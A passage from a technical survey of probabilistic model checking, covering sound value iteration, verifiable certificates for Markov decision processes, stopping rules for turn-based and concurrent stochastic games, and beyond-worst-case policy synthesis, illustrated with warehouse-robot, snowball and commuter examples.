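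The method of Chatterjee, JafariRaviz and colleagues starts with guessed values for a few selected states. It treats a selected state as a target with the guessed value, solves the rest of the model, and then applies one Bellman update to that state. If the updated value is higher than the guess, the true value is too, and likewise if it is lower. For the robot on ice, a guessed risk of 0.5 leads to an updated value of 0.4999996, so the true risk is below 0.5 and the next guess is 0.25. Each guess halves the remaining interval, so about 20 guesses narrow it to 10⁻⁶.

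For a Markov chain with n states, the number of updates this method needs grows with √n in the exponent instead of n. The method selects at most 9√n states to guess, and every other state is then at most about √n steps from a target, a guessed state or a state that cannot reach the target. It is an open question whether a similar result holds for MDPs when preprocessing is limited to polynomial time.

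The practical gain is smaller. Chatterjee, JafariRaviz and colleagues compared four methods on the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a public collection of models, and analysed the 474 instances that all four solved:

- In 170 instances, every method took at most 0.1 seconds.
- In 135, the slowest method took at most 10% longer than the fastest.
- In 83, one of the older methods was fastest. On these, sound value iteration was 1.16 times as fast as guessing on average.
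- In the remaining 86, guessing was fastest. It was on average 1.33 times as fast as interval iteration, 2.71 times as fast as optimistic value iteration and 1.28 times as fast as sound value iteration.

No method is best on every model. In *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (2026), Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues compared the main algorithms on three benchmark sets, using both floating-point numbers and exact fractions. They recommend value iteration, including the optimistic variant, as a sensible default, and other algorithms for specific settings.

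### Exploring only part of a large model

All these methods store every state of the model, and a model with more than a few million states may exceed the available time or memory. Brázdil and colleagues avoid building the whole model. Their algorithm simulates a path from the initial state, adds any new states it reaches, and updates the lower and upper bounds only along that path. It repeats this until the bounds at the initial state are close. Unvisited states keep the bounds 0 and 1, which are always correct.

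Like the cores of Křetínský and Meggendorfer, a search guided by bounds can leave out states that the agent is very unlikely to reach. Because it doesn't have to cover every policy, as a core does, it can also leave out states that the agent reaches only by taking a bad action, even if that action is likely to lead to them. For example, if one action reaches the goal with probability at least 0.8 and another with probability at most 0.6, the program doesn't need to explore what follows the second.

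End components cause trouble here too, because a simulation that follows the actions with the highest upper bounds can keep looping inside a component where those bounds stay at 1. The algorithm therefore looks for end components in the explored part of the model and handles them during the computation. For some models, it produces tight bounds after constructing a small fraction of the states, but it saves little work when most of the model affects the result.

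### Mistakes in the software

A program can contain mistakes even when the theorem it applies is correct. Kohlen and colleagues found a subtle omission in the published pseudocode for sound value iteration, which affects only one of 78 benchmark models. They also report that in mcsta, another model checker, interval iteration for expected rewards fails to converge on some inputs. Rounding also introduces errors, because computers normally store probabilities with limited precision.

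Kohlen and colleagues responded by proving an implementation of interval iteration correct, from the algorithm's definition down to low-level code. They used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The code rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the interval still contains the true value, though rounding can widen it. The proof does not guarantee that the interval becomes as narrow as the user asked, because rounding can keep the bounds apart. The verified code runs inside mcsta at speeds competitive with other leading tools.

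Verifying a large program is laborious, and each new optimisation needs a new proof. An unverified program can instead produce a certificate along with its answer. The certificate is a set of numbers that a much simpler program, the checker, can use to confirm the answer, so only the checker has to be correct.

### One inequality per state, and sometimes a ranking

*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann et al., 2025) presents certificates for every finite MDP. For an upper bound on a probability, the certificate is a number x(s) for each state s, with x = 1 at the target. The checker applies one Bellman update and confirms that no number rises, the same test used in optimistic value iteration.

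This is enough because value iteration from below starts with estimates no higher than x, and each Bellman update keeps them there. The update preserves order, so the new estimates are no higher than the updated x, which is itself no higher than x. Their limit, the true probability, is therefore also no higher than x.

To certify that the warehouse robot's lowest risk is 0, let x be 1 at "crash" and 0 elsewhere. In the aisle, the update gives min(0, 0.1) = 0, so the certificate passes. This check takes one update, whereas interval iteration on the original model would never have reached this bound. The certificate also gives a policy, which takes an action in each state s whose average next value of x is no higher than x(s). In the aisle, that action is "back".

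The reversed inequality is not enough to prove a lower bound. Suppose a faulty program outputs 1 as the probability of reaching the goal from both the dock and the aisle. In the aisle, the update gives max(1, 0.9) = 1, so it lowers no value and the reversed inequality holds, even though the true probabilities are below 1. The inequality proves only that x is no higher than the greatest fixed point. The true probabilities are the least fixed point, and the end component makes the greatest fixed point larger than the least.

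The certificate for a lower bound therefore includes a ranking function, which gives each state a whole number or infinity, with rank 0 at the target. Every state s with x(s) > 0 must have a finite rank and an action that meets two conditions. The average of x over the action's possible next states must be at least x(s), and at least one of those states must have a lower rank than s, which forces progress towards the target.

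For the false claim, "cross" fails the first condition because its average is 0.9. The aisle must therefore use "back", so the dock must have a lower rank than the aisle. But the dock's only action leads to the aisle, so the aisle must also have a lower rank than the dock. This is impossible, so the checker rejects the claim. For the correct claim of 0.9, "cross" meets both conditions, and the ranks are 0 for the goal, 1 for the aisle and 2 for the dock.

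A lower bound on the lowest probability has a stricter ranking condition. Every action, not only one, must have some chance of leading to a lower rank, because no policy should be able to avoid the target forever. The four cases are:

| Claim | Condition on x at every state | Ranking needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest probability is at most x | The update with min does not raise x | None |
| Highest probability is at most x | The update with max does not raise x | None |
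| Lowest probability is at least x | The update with min does not lower x | Every action may lead to a lower rank |
| Highest probability is at least x | The update with max does not lower x | Some action that keeps the average of x high enough may lead to a lower rank |

The simple cases matter most for safety. A bound in the first row proves that a policy with low enough risk exists, and a bound in the second proves that no policy is too risky. A ranking is necessary to prove that a threshold is unachievable or that the agent can reach its goal. For expected rewards, all four bounds need a ranking if a run that never reaches the target is assigned infinite reward.

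### Tests of the certificates

Interval iteration should yield certificates with almost no extra computation, since in exact arithmetic each of its lower and upper bounds already satisfies the inequality for x. Rounding to the nearest available number often breaks that inequality. To remedy this, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues tested rounding in the safe direction, as Kohlen and colleagues do, and smoothing, which replaces each updated estimate with a weighted average of the old and new ones. They also tested policy iteration, which repeatedly improves a whole policy, with exact fractions instead of rounded numbers.

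The experiments used 366 instances from the public benchmark set. None of these had non-trivial end components, so 71 models from other sources were added. Each run had four processor cores, 16 gigabytes of memory and 15 minutes. The program had to certify lower and upper bounds with a relative difference of at most 10⁻⁶ in every state.

All the certificates from exact policy iteration were valid, while plain interval iteration produced many invalid ones. The best variant of interval iteration combined safe rounding with light smoothing, giving the old estimate a weight of 0.05. Together, this variant and exact policy iteration solved and certified 396 of a reported 447 instances, although the two sets of instances as described add up to 437. Each method solved many instances that the other could not.

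Producing certificates typically took up to twice as long as ordinary exact policy iteration, and 1.5 to 4 times as long as ordinary interval iteration. It usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, and usually ran out of time for those with more than ten million. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues also built a checker with a correctness proof in Isabelle/HOL. It usually finished within 30 seconds on models with up to a million states, and much of that time was spent reading the files. Checking certificates during development exposed bugs in the team's own additions to Storm. The proof does not cover the code that reads the files or the software that turns a model's written description into an MDP, so a mistake in either could still produce a valid certificate for the wrong model.

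### Certifying the end components

A program that collapses end components can also make a mistake in finding them. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) provides certificates for this step. For each claimed component, the program picks one state as the root and numbers all the states in two ways. In the forward numbering, each state other than the root has an action that is certain to stay in the component and may lead to a lower-numbered state, so the agent can reach the root from any state in the component. In the backward numbering, each state other than the root can be reached in one step from a lower-numbered state, again by an action that is certain to stay in the component, so the agent can reach every state from the root. If the dock is the root, the dock is numbered 0 and the aisle 1 in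 both numberings.

This shows that a set is an end component, but not that it is maximal. To show that, the program ranks whole components, treating each state outside them as its own group. Every exit must have some chance of leading to a group of lower rank. "Goal" and "crash" have no exits, so they get rank 0. The component of dock and aisle gets rank 1, because "cross" may lead to "goal".

If a larger end component combined several groups, one of them would have the lowest rank. The agent must be able to leave that group for the others, so the component would contain one of the group's exits. That exit can lead to a group of lower rank, which the component must also contain because it is closed. This contradicts the first group having the lowest rank, so no such component exists. If a faulty program listed the dock and the aisle as separate groups, "go" and "back" would both be exits.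 Each group would then need a lower rank than the other, so no certificate would exist.

Breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting point, finds all these numbers quickly. Earlier certificates relied on linear programming or value iteration to show that components were maximal. Baier and colleagues tested their certificates on 167 benchmark instances with a limit of ten minutes per run. For about 88% of the models, certification added less than 25% to the time needed to find the components. The few models for which certification nearly doubled the time or exceeded the limit had more than 15 million states or many components.

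Baier and colleagues also certify combinations of requirements, such as requiring a server to answer every request with probability above 0.9 and fail with probability below 0.01. Across 165 instances, certification often at most doubled the running time, but a few instances were much slower. A certificate that no end component satisfies several automaton conditions at once may be exponentially large in the number of conditions. Baier and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a component exists is NP-complete, so short certificates of its absence are unlikely in general.

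## When the environment is an opponent

The methods in the previous section assume that chance alone determines how the environment responds. A stochastic game adds an opponent, which makes end components harder to handle because two players with opposite aims may both choose actions within the same one.

### What the value guarantees

In a turn-based stochastic game, each state belongs to either the agent or the opponent, who chooses the action there. Chance then picks the next state, as in an MDP. The value V(s) is the highest probability of reaching the target from s that the agent can guarantee whatever the opponent does. It satisfies the same equations as in an MDP, except that the opponent's states take a minimum over actions instead of a maximum.

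Eisentraut, Kelmendi and colleagues (2022), in *Value iteration for simple stochastic games*, note that both players have optimal policies that are memoryless. If the agent follows such a policy π*, then for every policy τ of the opponent,

Pr(reach the target from s under π* and τ) ≥ V(s).

From state s, the agent's optimal policy π* reaches the target with probability at least V(s), even if the opponent remembers the whole run, acts at random or knows π* in advance. This guarantee is easy to check. Once the agent commits to π*, only the opponent has choices left, so the game becomes an MDP, and a program can compute the lowest probability of reaching the target in it. No policy can guarantee more than V(s), because the opponent's optimal policy keeps the probability at or below V(s) whatever the agent does.

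With the roles reversed, the same argument guarantees an upper limit on risk.

### How hard the value is to compute

Deciding whether V(s) is at least p is a problem in both NP and coNP, the classes of problems with short proofs of "yes" and of "no" respectively. A memoryless policy for the agent can prove that V(s) is at least p, because a program can fix the policy and solve the remaining MDP in polynomial time. A policy for the opponent can prove in the same way that V(s) is less than p. Most natural problems in both classes turned out to have polynomial-time algorithms, but none was known for this one before 2026. *Faster Algorithm for Turn-based Stochastic Games with Bounded Treewidth*, by Chatterjee, Meggendorfer and colleagues, described the algorithms known until then: a randomised one took less than exponential time, but every deterministic one was exponential in the worst case.

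The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, which solve 372 open problems in mathematics, include a deterministic algorithm for stochastic games. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) compares the release with three decades of progress in theoretical computer science. According to *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026), the algorithm needs 2^O((log L)²) operations for an input of L bits, which is more than any polynomial but far less than an exponential. Ignoring constants, it needs 2¹⁰⁰ operations for 1,024 bits, while an algorithm that takes 2^L operations needs 2¹⁰²⁴.

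The algorithm decides whether the agent can secure a mean payoff of at least zero. It can therefore decide whether the agent can reach a target with probability at least p, if the agent receives a reward of 1 − p for every step at the target and −p for every other step. A run that reaches the target and stays there has a mean payoff of 1 − p, and any other run has −p. The expected mean payoff is then Pr(reach the target) − p, which is at least zero exactly when the probability is at least p.

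Lu and colleagues prove that exact values can be computed in polynomial time if the number k of random vertices, where chance decides the move, is fixed. Their bound is N^O(2^k) for a game of size N. Each extra random vertex can double the exponent, so the result suits games with very few of them. A warehouse where wheels may slip at every step has far too many. No one yet knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for all stochastic games.

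Practical tools mostly use value iteration. PRISM-games stopped when two successive estimates were close. As in MDPs, this can give arbitrarily wrong results. Eisentraut and colleagues discuss two older ways to get a guarantee. One runs value iteration for an exponential number of steps and rounds the result to the exact value, which is infeasible even for small games. The other gives every action a tiny chance of ending the game, but in a game with 27 states, that chance would already have to be smaller than standard machine precision.

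### Two states and two players

Suppose that the agent owns a state p and the opponent owns a state q. Each player can pass play to the other state or exit, and an exit leads either to the target or to failure. If both players keep passing, play stays in p and q forever, so the two states form an end component. (In a game, the definition treats the two players as one.)

First, suppose that exiting reaches the target with probability 0.8 from p and 0.3 from q. The agent exits from p immediately, because if it passed, the opponent would exit from q and lower the probability to 0.3. The opponent likewise exits from q immediately, since passing would let the agent exit from p and raise the probability to 0.8. The values are therefore 0.8 at p and 0.3 at q.

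Collapsing fails in this game because it requires all states in an end component to have the same value, as they do in an MDP. A merged state would have the value 0.8 if the agent chose between the exits and 0.3 if the opponent did, and either value would be wrong for one of the two states.

Now suppose the exit from p is worth 0.4 and the exit from q is worth 0.9. The opponent no longer benefits from exiting and can return play to p every time. If the agent also keeps passing, play never reaches the target and the opponent wins. The agent therefore has to exit from p eventually, so the value is 0.4 at both states.

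Interval iteration, with its lower and upper bounds, behaves very differently in the two games:

| Updates | p, exits 0.8 and 0.3 | q, exits 0.8 and 0.3 | p, exits 0.4 and 0.9 | q, exits 0.4 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 to 1 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.4 to 1 | 0 to 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| 3 and later | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.9 |

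If the maximizer's exit has value 0.8 and the minimizer's has value 0.3, the upper and lower bounds meet after two updates. If the values are 0.4 and 0.9 instead, the upper bounds never fall below 0.9, because each state's bound depends on the other's. Any common value v from 0.4 to 0.9 satisfies both v = max(0.4, v) and v = min(0.9, v), and iteration from above stops at the largest.

An upper bound that gets stuck above the true risk can prevent a program from certifying a safe policy. Suppose the opponent controls p and the agent controls q, and their exits lead to a crash with probabilities 0.4 and 0.9 respectively. The agent can hold its risk at 0.4 by always passing, but an upper bound stuck at 0.9 does not prove that the risk is below a threshold of, say, 0.5.

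### Best exits and deflating

*Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Kelmendi, Krämer and colleagues, 2018) solved this problem with the first practical stopping rule for such games. The rule compares the two players' best exits from an end component. The agent's best exit is the highest value among its exits, or 0 if it has none. The opponent's is the lowest value among its exits, or 1 if it has none.

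An end component is bloated if the opponent's best exit has a higher value than the agent's. Both players then prefer the inflated estimates inside the component to leaving it. For example, the component {p, q} is bloated if the agent's best exit is worth 0.4 and the opponent's 0.9, but not if they are worth 0.8 and 0.3. Kelmendi and colleagues prove that ordinary interval iteration converges exactly when every bloated component is trivial, such as one from which no path leads to the target. In an MDP the opponent has no exits, so every component whose best exit is worth less than 1 is bloated. Adding a second player can therefore make some components easier to handle.

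The 2018 paper also stated that assigning the same number to every state of the component gives a fixed point, as long as the number lies between the values of the two best exits. Eisentraut and colleagues later found a counterexample and proved a weaker statement that is still enough for the convergence result.

An end component is simple if every state in it has the value of the agent's best exit. The opponent can keep the agent from that exit only by taking another that is at least as good for the agent. If the exits from p and q have values 0.4 and 0.9, the component {p, q} is simple because both states have the value 0.4. It is not simple if the exits have values 0.8 and 0.3, because q then has the value 0.3, which is below the agent's best exit of 0.8.

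A program could safely collapse every simple component if it could identify them, but whether a component is simple depends on the values the program is trying to compute. Suppose the opponent controls a middle state and can move left or right, to states the agent controls. From either state, the agent can return to the middle or exit, with success probability 0.4 on the left and 0.6 on the right. The opponent always moves left, so the left and middle states have value 0.4 and form a simple component, while the right state has value 0.6. If the probabilities were swapped, the middle and right states would form the simple component instead, and if the probabilities were equal, all three states would. When the exits lead into other parts of a large game, the program may reach their values only in the limit, and it may never determine which case applies.

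Deflating avoids the decision. It leaves the states as they are and lowers their upper bounds. Each round has four steps:

1. Apply a Bellman update to all the lower and upper bounds.
2. In each of the opponent's states, set aside every action that leads to a higher lower bound than the state itself has. These actions currently look like mistakes for the opponent.
3. Find the maximal end components of what remains. These are the candidates for simple components.
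4. In each candidate, compute the agent's best exit from the current upper bounds, and lower any upper bound that exceeds it.

With exits of 0.4 and 0.9 again, the lower bound at q is still 0 after the first update. Both of the opponent's actions appear better than that for the agent, so there is no candidate. After the second update, both lower bounds are 0.4. The algorithm sets aside the opponent's exit, worth 0.9, but keeps the pass to p, worth 0.4, which makes {p, q} a candidate. The agent's only exit from it is worth 0.4, so both upper bounds drop from 0.9 to 0.4 and the computation is finished.

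With exits of 0.8 and 0.3, step 2 sets aside the opponent's pass instead. The two states no longer form an end component, so the algorithm deflates nothing. In the game with three states, step 2 sets aside the move to the right, so step 4 lowers the bounds of the left and middle states to 0.4. The next Bellman update lowers the right state's bound to 0.6.

A wrong guess in step 3 never makes the bounds wrong, because the algorithm only lowers them to the agent's best exit from an end component. The opponent can choose never to leave, so the agent cannot do better there than that exit. After a wrong guess, the bounds may stay higher than necessary until a later round finds a better candidate. Kelmendi and colleagues prove that the bounds converge, so the algorithm stops for every precision ε > 0.

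### What the guarantee costs in computing time

Kelmendi and colleagues added deflating to PRISM-games and compared it with the tool's ordinary value iteration, which gives no error bound. They also tested a version that simulates runs and updates only the states it visits. In the simulations, the agent takes the action with the highest upper bound and the opponent the one with the lowest lower bound. The models mdsm and cloud each appear in two variants, and times are in seconds:

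| Model | States | Maximal simple components | Ordinary | Deflating | Deflating with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mdsm, property 1 | 62,245 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 17 |
| mdsm, property 2 | 62,245 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 29 |
| cdmsn | 1,240 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| cloud, N = 5 | 8,842 | 4,421 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| cloud, N = 6 | 34,954 | 17,477 | 6 | 59 | 4 |

The guarantee adds almost no running time when there is one simple component. With thousands of components, deflating took over 80% of the running time, because every round has to find the end components again. Simulation helped on the larger cloud model, where it explored only 570 states. The models were few and small, so these results are weak evidence about games with millions of states. On MDPs, where both methods apply, deflating and collapsing performed similarly.

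*Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Azeem, Křetínský and Weininger, 2024) extends Quatmann and Katoen's sound value iteration to games. In a small game where one action often returns play to the same state, interval iteration needed 685 iterations and the new method needed two.

Deflating cannot be applied directly to sound value iteration, because sound value iteration keeps no separate upper bound for each state. In a 2025 conference paper on the same method, Azeem and colleagues show how an obvious repair can fail. In their example, the agent controls two states, A and B, and can move between them. An attempt to exit from A succeeds, fails or leaves play in A, each with probability 1/3. An attempt from B succeeds with probability 0.4, fails with probability 0.4 and leaves play in B with probability 0.2. An agent that keeps trying succeeds with probability 1/2 from either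 state.

After one attempt, the upper bounds are 2/3 for the exit from A and 0.6 for the exit from B, so A looks better. A second attempt lowers A's bound to 5/9, and B now looks better. If the algorithm then makes A pass to B, it loses the progress it had made at A. The same thing happens in reverse, so the bounds never improve. An artificial "delay" action prevents this by keeping a state's old estimates whenever an update would raise its upper bound. The algorithm also searches repeatedly for the best exits of smaller components inside each larger one.

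Azeem and colleagues compared how many iterations sound value iteration and interval iteration with deflating needed on 40 game instances. Each method needed fewer on 10 instances, and they tied on the other 20. On one family of models with many probabilistic loops, the advantage of sound value iteration grew with the size of the model. Deflating did better on the cloud model. Because the implementation was a prototype, they did not compare running times, and they stress that they were not trying to build a faster tool.

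### When both players move at once

In a concurrent game, both players choose an action at the same time in each state, and the pair of actions determines the probabilities of the next state. This can model two vehicles entering a junction at the same moment, with neither driver knowing what the other will do.

*Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* illustrates the difference with a snowball fight. A player wants to get home dry, and the opponent has one snowball. In each round, the player hides or runs while the opponent throws or waits. A throw hits a running player but misses a hiding one, who can then get home safely. If the opponent waits, a running player gets home, while a hiding player faces the same choice again in the next round.

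A player who always hides never gets home if the opponent waits, and a player who always runs gets hit if the opponent throws. If the player instead runs with a small probability ε in each round, an opponent who throws hits with probability at most ε, and against an opponent who never throws, the player eventually gets home with probability one. The player can therefore get home with probability at least 1 − ε for every ε > 0, so the value of the game is 1. No policy attains this value, because any policy that sometimes runs risks a hit, and under one that never runs the game may never end. This is the limit-sure case from the first section.

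An agent that has to avoid unsafe states is in a better position because it always has a policy that attains the value, although the policy may need to choose actions at random. The agent can therefore meet a risk threshold equal to the lowest risk it can guarantee.

Each Bellman update now has to solve a small game. Suppose the player may slip, so that running while the opponent waits leads home, to a fall in the snow or back to the same state, with probability 1/3 each. If x is the current estimate of the player's chance, the outcomes are:

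| | Opponent throws | Opponent waits |
|---|---|---|
| Player runs | 0 | (1 + x)/3 |
| Player hides | 1 | x |

With x = 0, the player does best by running with probability 3/4, which secures 0.25. The next lower bound is about 0.36, and the lower bounds rise to the true value of 0.5. With x = 1, hiding gives 1 in both columns, so the upper bound stays at 1 forever.

An end component is again the cause, because play can stay in the same state if one player hides and the other waits. But here both players' choices determine whether play leaves, and each may choose at random. The 2025 paper therefore classifies probability distributions over actions instead of single actions. A distribution is hazardous if it is optimal for the current bounds, does better than every distribution that gives play a chance of leaving whatever the opponent does, and lets the opponent keep play inside. "Always hide"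 is hazardous when x = 1. The deflating step focuses on policies that make progress out of the component and lowers the upper bound to what the agent can achieve outside. In the snowball game, a player who leaves by running while the opponent waits gets home half the time, which matches the true value.

Two earlier stopping rules for concurrent games had failed. One could produce an "upper bound" below the true value, and the other did not converge on games with end components. The new rule is correct, but concurrent games remain harder to solve than turn-based ones. Values can be irrational, and value iteration can need a number of steps doubly exponential in the number of states. The upper bounds don't improve this worst case, but they let the program stop early on easier games.

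### The price of assuming an opponent

A designer could avoid the difficulties of concurrent games by letting the opponent see the agent's action before replying. The resulting bound is still correct for opponents who move at the same time, since extra information can only help them. But in the snowball fight, the opponent would throw whenever the player ran and wait whenever the player hid. The value would then be 0, compared with 0.5 in the concurrent game with slipping and 1 in the concurrent game without it.

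The value of a game is what the agent can guarantee against any behaviour that the rules allow, whether hostile, random or helpful. A designer can also let the opponent choose unknown transition probabilities. But the guarantee does not cover actions that the model leaves out, and the value may be far below what the agent would achieve in practice.

Suppose that exiting from p reaches the target with probability 0.4 and exiting from q reaches it with probability 0.9. The agent controls p, and a machine controls q, tossing a fair coin to decide whether to pass or exit. If the agent always passes, the machine eventually exits, so the agent reaches the target with probability 0.9 instead of 0.4. The same is true if the machine exits only once in a thousand visits, though the agent has to wait longer. But if a hostile opponent controls q and always passes back, an agent that always passes never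 reaches the target.

The agent can do well in both cases if it has some memory. Suppose it starts at p, passes up to ten times and then exits. A hostile opponent can still reduce its probability of reaching the target to 0.4, but no lower. Against the coin-tossing machine, play returns ten times in a row with probability 1/1,024, so that probability is 0.9 − 0.5/1,024, or about 0.8995.

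## Guaranteeing a worst case while maximising the average

A commuter has to reach work within 60 minutes and wants a short journey on average. Driving takes 33 minutes on average but sometimes more than 60, and cycling takes 45. Bruyère and colleagues use this example to show that the commuter can get a shorter average than cycling without ever being late. The commuter tries to take the train, but goes home and cycles after three delays in a row. This takes about 37.45 minutes on average and never more than 58.

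The plan needs memory because the commuter has to count the delays. If a commuter always makes the same choice in the same place, waiting once for a delayed train means waiting again at every further delay, possibly until the hour is over.

Bruyère and colleagues call the general problem beyond-worst-case synthesis. They start from a game in which the opponent may do anything the rules allow, and add a stochastic model of how the opponent usually behaves. Let f be a number that measures how well a run went, μ the worst-case threshold, and ν a higher threshold for the average. The problem is to find a finite-memory policy that meets two conditions:

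- f > μ on every run, whatever the opponent does.
- E(f) > ν if the opponent follows the stochastic model.

### Journeys with a deadline

For a journey, f is a total to be minimised, so the inequalities are reversed. Bruyère and colleagues first record the running total in each state and delete every state from which the opponent can push the total up to the limit. They then minimise the expected total in what remains.

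Suppose the total cost must stay below 8. A direct route costs 5. Trying a shortcut costs 1, and if it fails, returning to the start costs another 1. After one failure, the agent can still take the direct route for a total of 7. After a second failure, the direct route would bring the total to 9, so the first stage rules out a second attempt. The best remaining policy tries the shortcut once and takes the direct route if it fails.

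The number of states in this method grows with the value of the limit, so a limit of a million may require a million copies of each original state. Bruyère and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which makes a polynomial-time algorithm unlikely.

The two stages do not work for mean payoff. An agent can lose for a million steps and still bring its long-run average back up, so no running total can show that the agent has failed. No obvious finite model contains exactly the safe policies.

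### The algorithm for long-run averages

For mean payoff, the algorithm of Bruyère and colleagues relies on end components. It assumes a worst-case threshold of 0. For any other threshold a/b, it first replaces every reward r with br − a, which moves the threshold to 0. It then takes four steps:

1. Find the states from which the agent can keep its mean payoff above 0 against every opponent, and discard all others.
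2. Let the opponent follow its stochastic model, which turns the game into an MDP, and find the maximal winning end components of this MDP.
3. Set every reward outside these components to 0.
4. Compute the highest expected mean payoff. A suitable policy exists exactly when this number is greater than ν.

Step 1 is necessary because no finite part of a run affects its mean payoff. If the agent enters a state from which the opponent can hold the mean payoff at 0 or below, the rewards it collected earlier can't prevent this.

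A winning end component is one in which the agent can keep its mean payoff above the threshold from every state, even if an opponent picks the outcome of every random transition. To find the maximal ones, the algorithm computes the ordinary maximal end components and solves a game inside each. If the opponent can win from some states, the algorithm deletes those states and decomposes the rest again, because a losing component can contain a winning one. For example, an agent might have to repeat a low-reward action until it reaches a high-reward state. It will get there with probability one, but an opponent could make every attempt fail, so the component as a whole is losing even though the high-reward state on its own is a winning component.

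Step 3 relies on a stronger version of de Alfaro's theorem: a finite-memory policy that meets the worst-case threshold settles in a winning end component with probability one. A finite-memory policy turns the MDP into a finite Markov chain. If this chain had a positive probability of settling in a losing component, an opponent choosing among the possible outcomes there could hold the mean payoff at 0 or below. The resulting run might have probability zero, but it would still be possible, so the policy would not meet the threshold. Rewards outside the winning components therefore cannot add to the average. Every winning component has a positive average, so after step 3, settling in any of them is better than staying elsewhere for a reward of 0.

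Bruyère and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a game that has three maximal end components, whose best averages are 4, 3 and 2. The component worth 4 is losing, because the opponent can choose a reward of −1 there every time, so the best average the agent can approach is 3. The agent heads for the component worth 3 for a fixed number of steps. If it has arrived by then, it starts a policy designed for that component. Otherwise it switches permanently to a policy that secures the worst case. After six steps it has arrived with probability only 3/8, but more steps and longer phases inside the component bring its average as close to 3 as the designer wants.

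### A component with a bold and a careful action

The policy inside a winning component is easiest to follow with one state and two actions. "Bold" gives a reward of 9 or −3 with equal probability, averaging 3. "Careful" always gives a reward of 1. The worst-case threshold is 0.

An agent that always plays bold has an average reward of 3, but its reward could be −3 at every step. Any memoryless policy that plays bold with positive probability also allows this run. The only safe memoryless policy therefore always plays careful, for an average of 1.

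Bruyère and colleagues combine the two actions with the help of a counter:

1. Play bold K times and add up the rewards.
2. If the sum is positive, return to step 1. Otherwise play careful 3K + 1 times and then return to step 1.

The bold phase loses at most 3K, so a careful phase can always bring the round's total to at least 1. A round has at most 4K + 1 steps, so the mean payoff of every run is at least 1/(4K + 1), which is above 0.

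To compute the average, let p be the probability that a bold phase leads to a careful one. A round then has an expected total of 3K + p(3K + 1) and an expected length of K + p(3K + 1). The long-run average is the first number divided by the second. For K = 20, a bold phase with w wins pays 12w − 60, so a careful phase follows if there are five wins or fewer. This has probability 0.0207, and the average is about 61.26/21.26 = 2.88. Other values of K give:

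| K | Careful steps, if needed | Probability of a careful phase | Average | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 0.1875 | 2.25 | 1/21 |
| 10 | 31 | 0.0547 | 2.71 | 1/41 |
| 20 | 61 | 0.0207 | 2.88 | 1/81 |
| 40 | 121 | 0.0011 | 2.99 | 1/161 |

As K grows, the length of careful phases grows in proportion to K, but their probability is at most e^(−K/8) by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random numbers. The product p(3K + 1) therefore tends to zero and the average tends to 3. No finite-memory policy attains 3, because a safe one must spend some fixed share of its time on careful steps.

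The agent has to keep track of the sum. If it played 3K + 1 careful steps after every bold phase, including the profitable ones, its average would be close to 1.5 for large K.

The same method works in any winning end component. The bold phase follows a policy with the best average, and the careful phase follows a policy with the best worst case. Let n be the number of states, W the largest reward or loss on a single step, and μ* > 0 the mean payoff that the careful policy secures. Bruyère and colleagues set the length of the careful phase to

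L = ⌊(KW + nW + nμ*)/μ*⌋ + 1.

The term KW covers the largest possible loss in the bold phase. The terms with n are there because the careful policy guarantees a profit only on complete cycles, and up to n of its steps may fall outside one. L still grows only in proportion to K, so the agent can keep the worst-case guarantee and get as close as it likes to the best average of the component. In the example, this holds for any threshold below 1.

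Without "careful", the component is losing despite its average of 3, because nothing can make up for a long series of losses. Step 3 of the algorithm then sets its rewards to 0. If the only other component gives a reward of 1 on every step, the best average the agent can achieve while keeping the guarantee falls from almost 3 to 1.

### When the environment departs from its model

The worst-case guarantee does not depend on the probabilities. Suppose that "bold" actually yields a reward of 9 with probability 0.2, so that an agent that always played it would average −0.6 per step. With K = 20, about 80% of bold phases then lead to a careful one. The average drops from 2.88 to about 0.54, but the mean payoff of every run is still above 0.

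The environment might also make a transition that has probability zero in the stochastic model. Suppose, for example, that "careful" can yield −5 in this way. The definition of a winning end component ignores such transitions because they cannot affect the average, but the worst-case guarantee has to cover them. The agent therefore watches for them, and as soon as one occurs, it switches permanently to a policy that meets the guarantee against every opponent.

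Step 1 of the algorithm ensures that such a policy exists, although it may have to leave the component. In the example, the agent could move to a charging dock, where it receives a reward of 1 on every step. Without this exit, step 1 would have discarded the state. The precaution does not lower the average, because the agent never needs it under the stochastic model.

### Computing time and memory

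The algorithm solves only polynomially many mean-payoff games, and its other steps take polynomial time. Bruyère and colleagues concluded that the problem is in both NP and coNP, and that it would be solvable in polynomial time if mean-payoff games were. These games have no random vertices, because an opponent picks every outcome. Lu, Xiao and Fang's polynomial-time result for games with a fixed number of random vertices therefore covers them, so beyond-worst-case synthesis for mean payoff also takes polynomial time.

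The policies can still need a lot of memory. The agent has to remember how many bold steps it has taken and how many it has won, or how many careful steps remain. This takes up to 271 memory states for K = 20 and up to 941 for K = 40. Bruyère and colleagues also construct games in which the memory has to grow with the size of the rewards. In these games, making up for a loss of X takes more than X/2 safe rounds, so after a loss of one million the agent has to count to 500,001.

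With unlimited memory, the agent could achieve an average of exactly 3 in the bold and careful component by making the bold phases longer and longer, so that the share of careful steps tends to zero. To stay strictly above 0 on every run, it would also have to keep the average of each round above some fixed positive margin.

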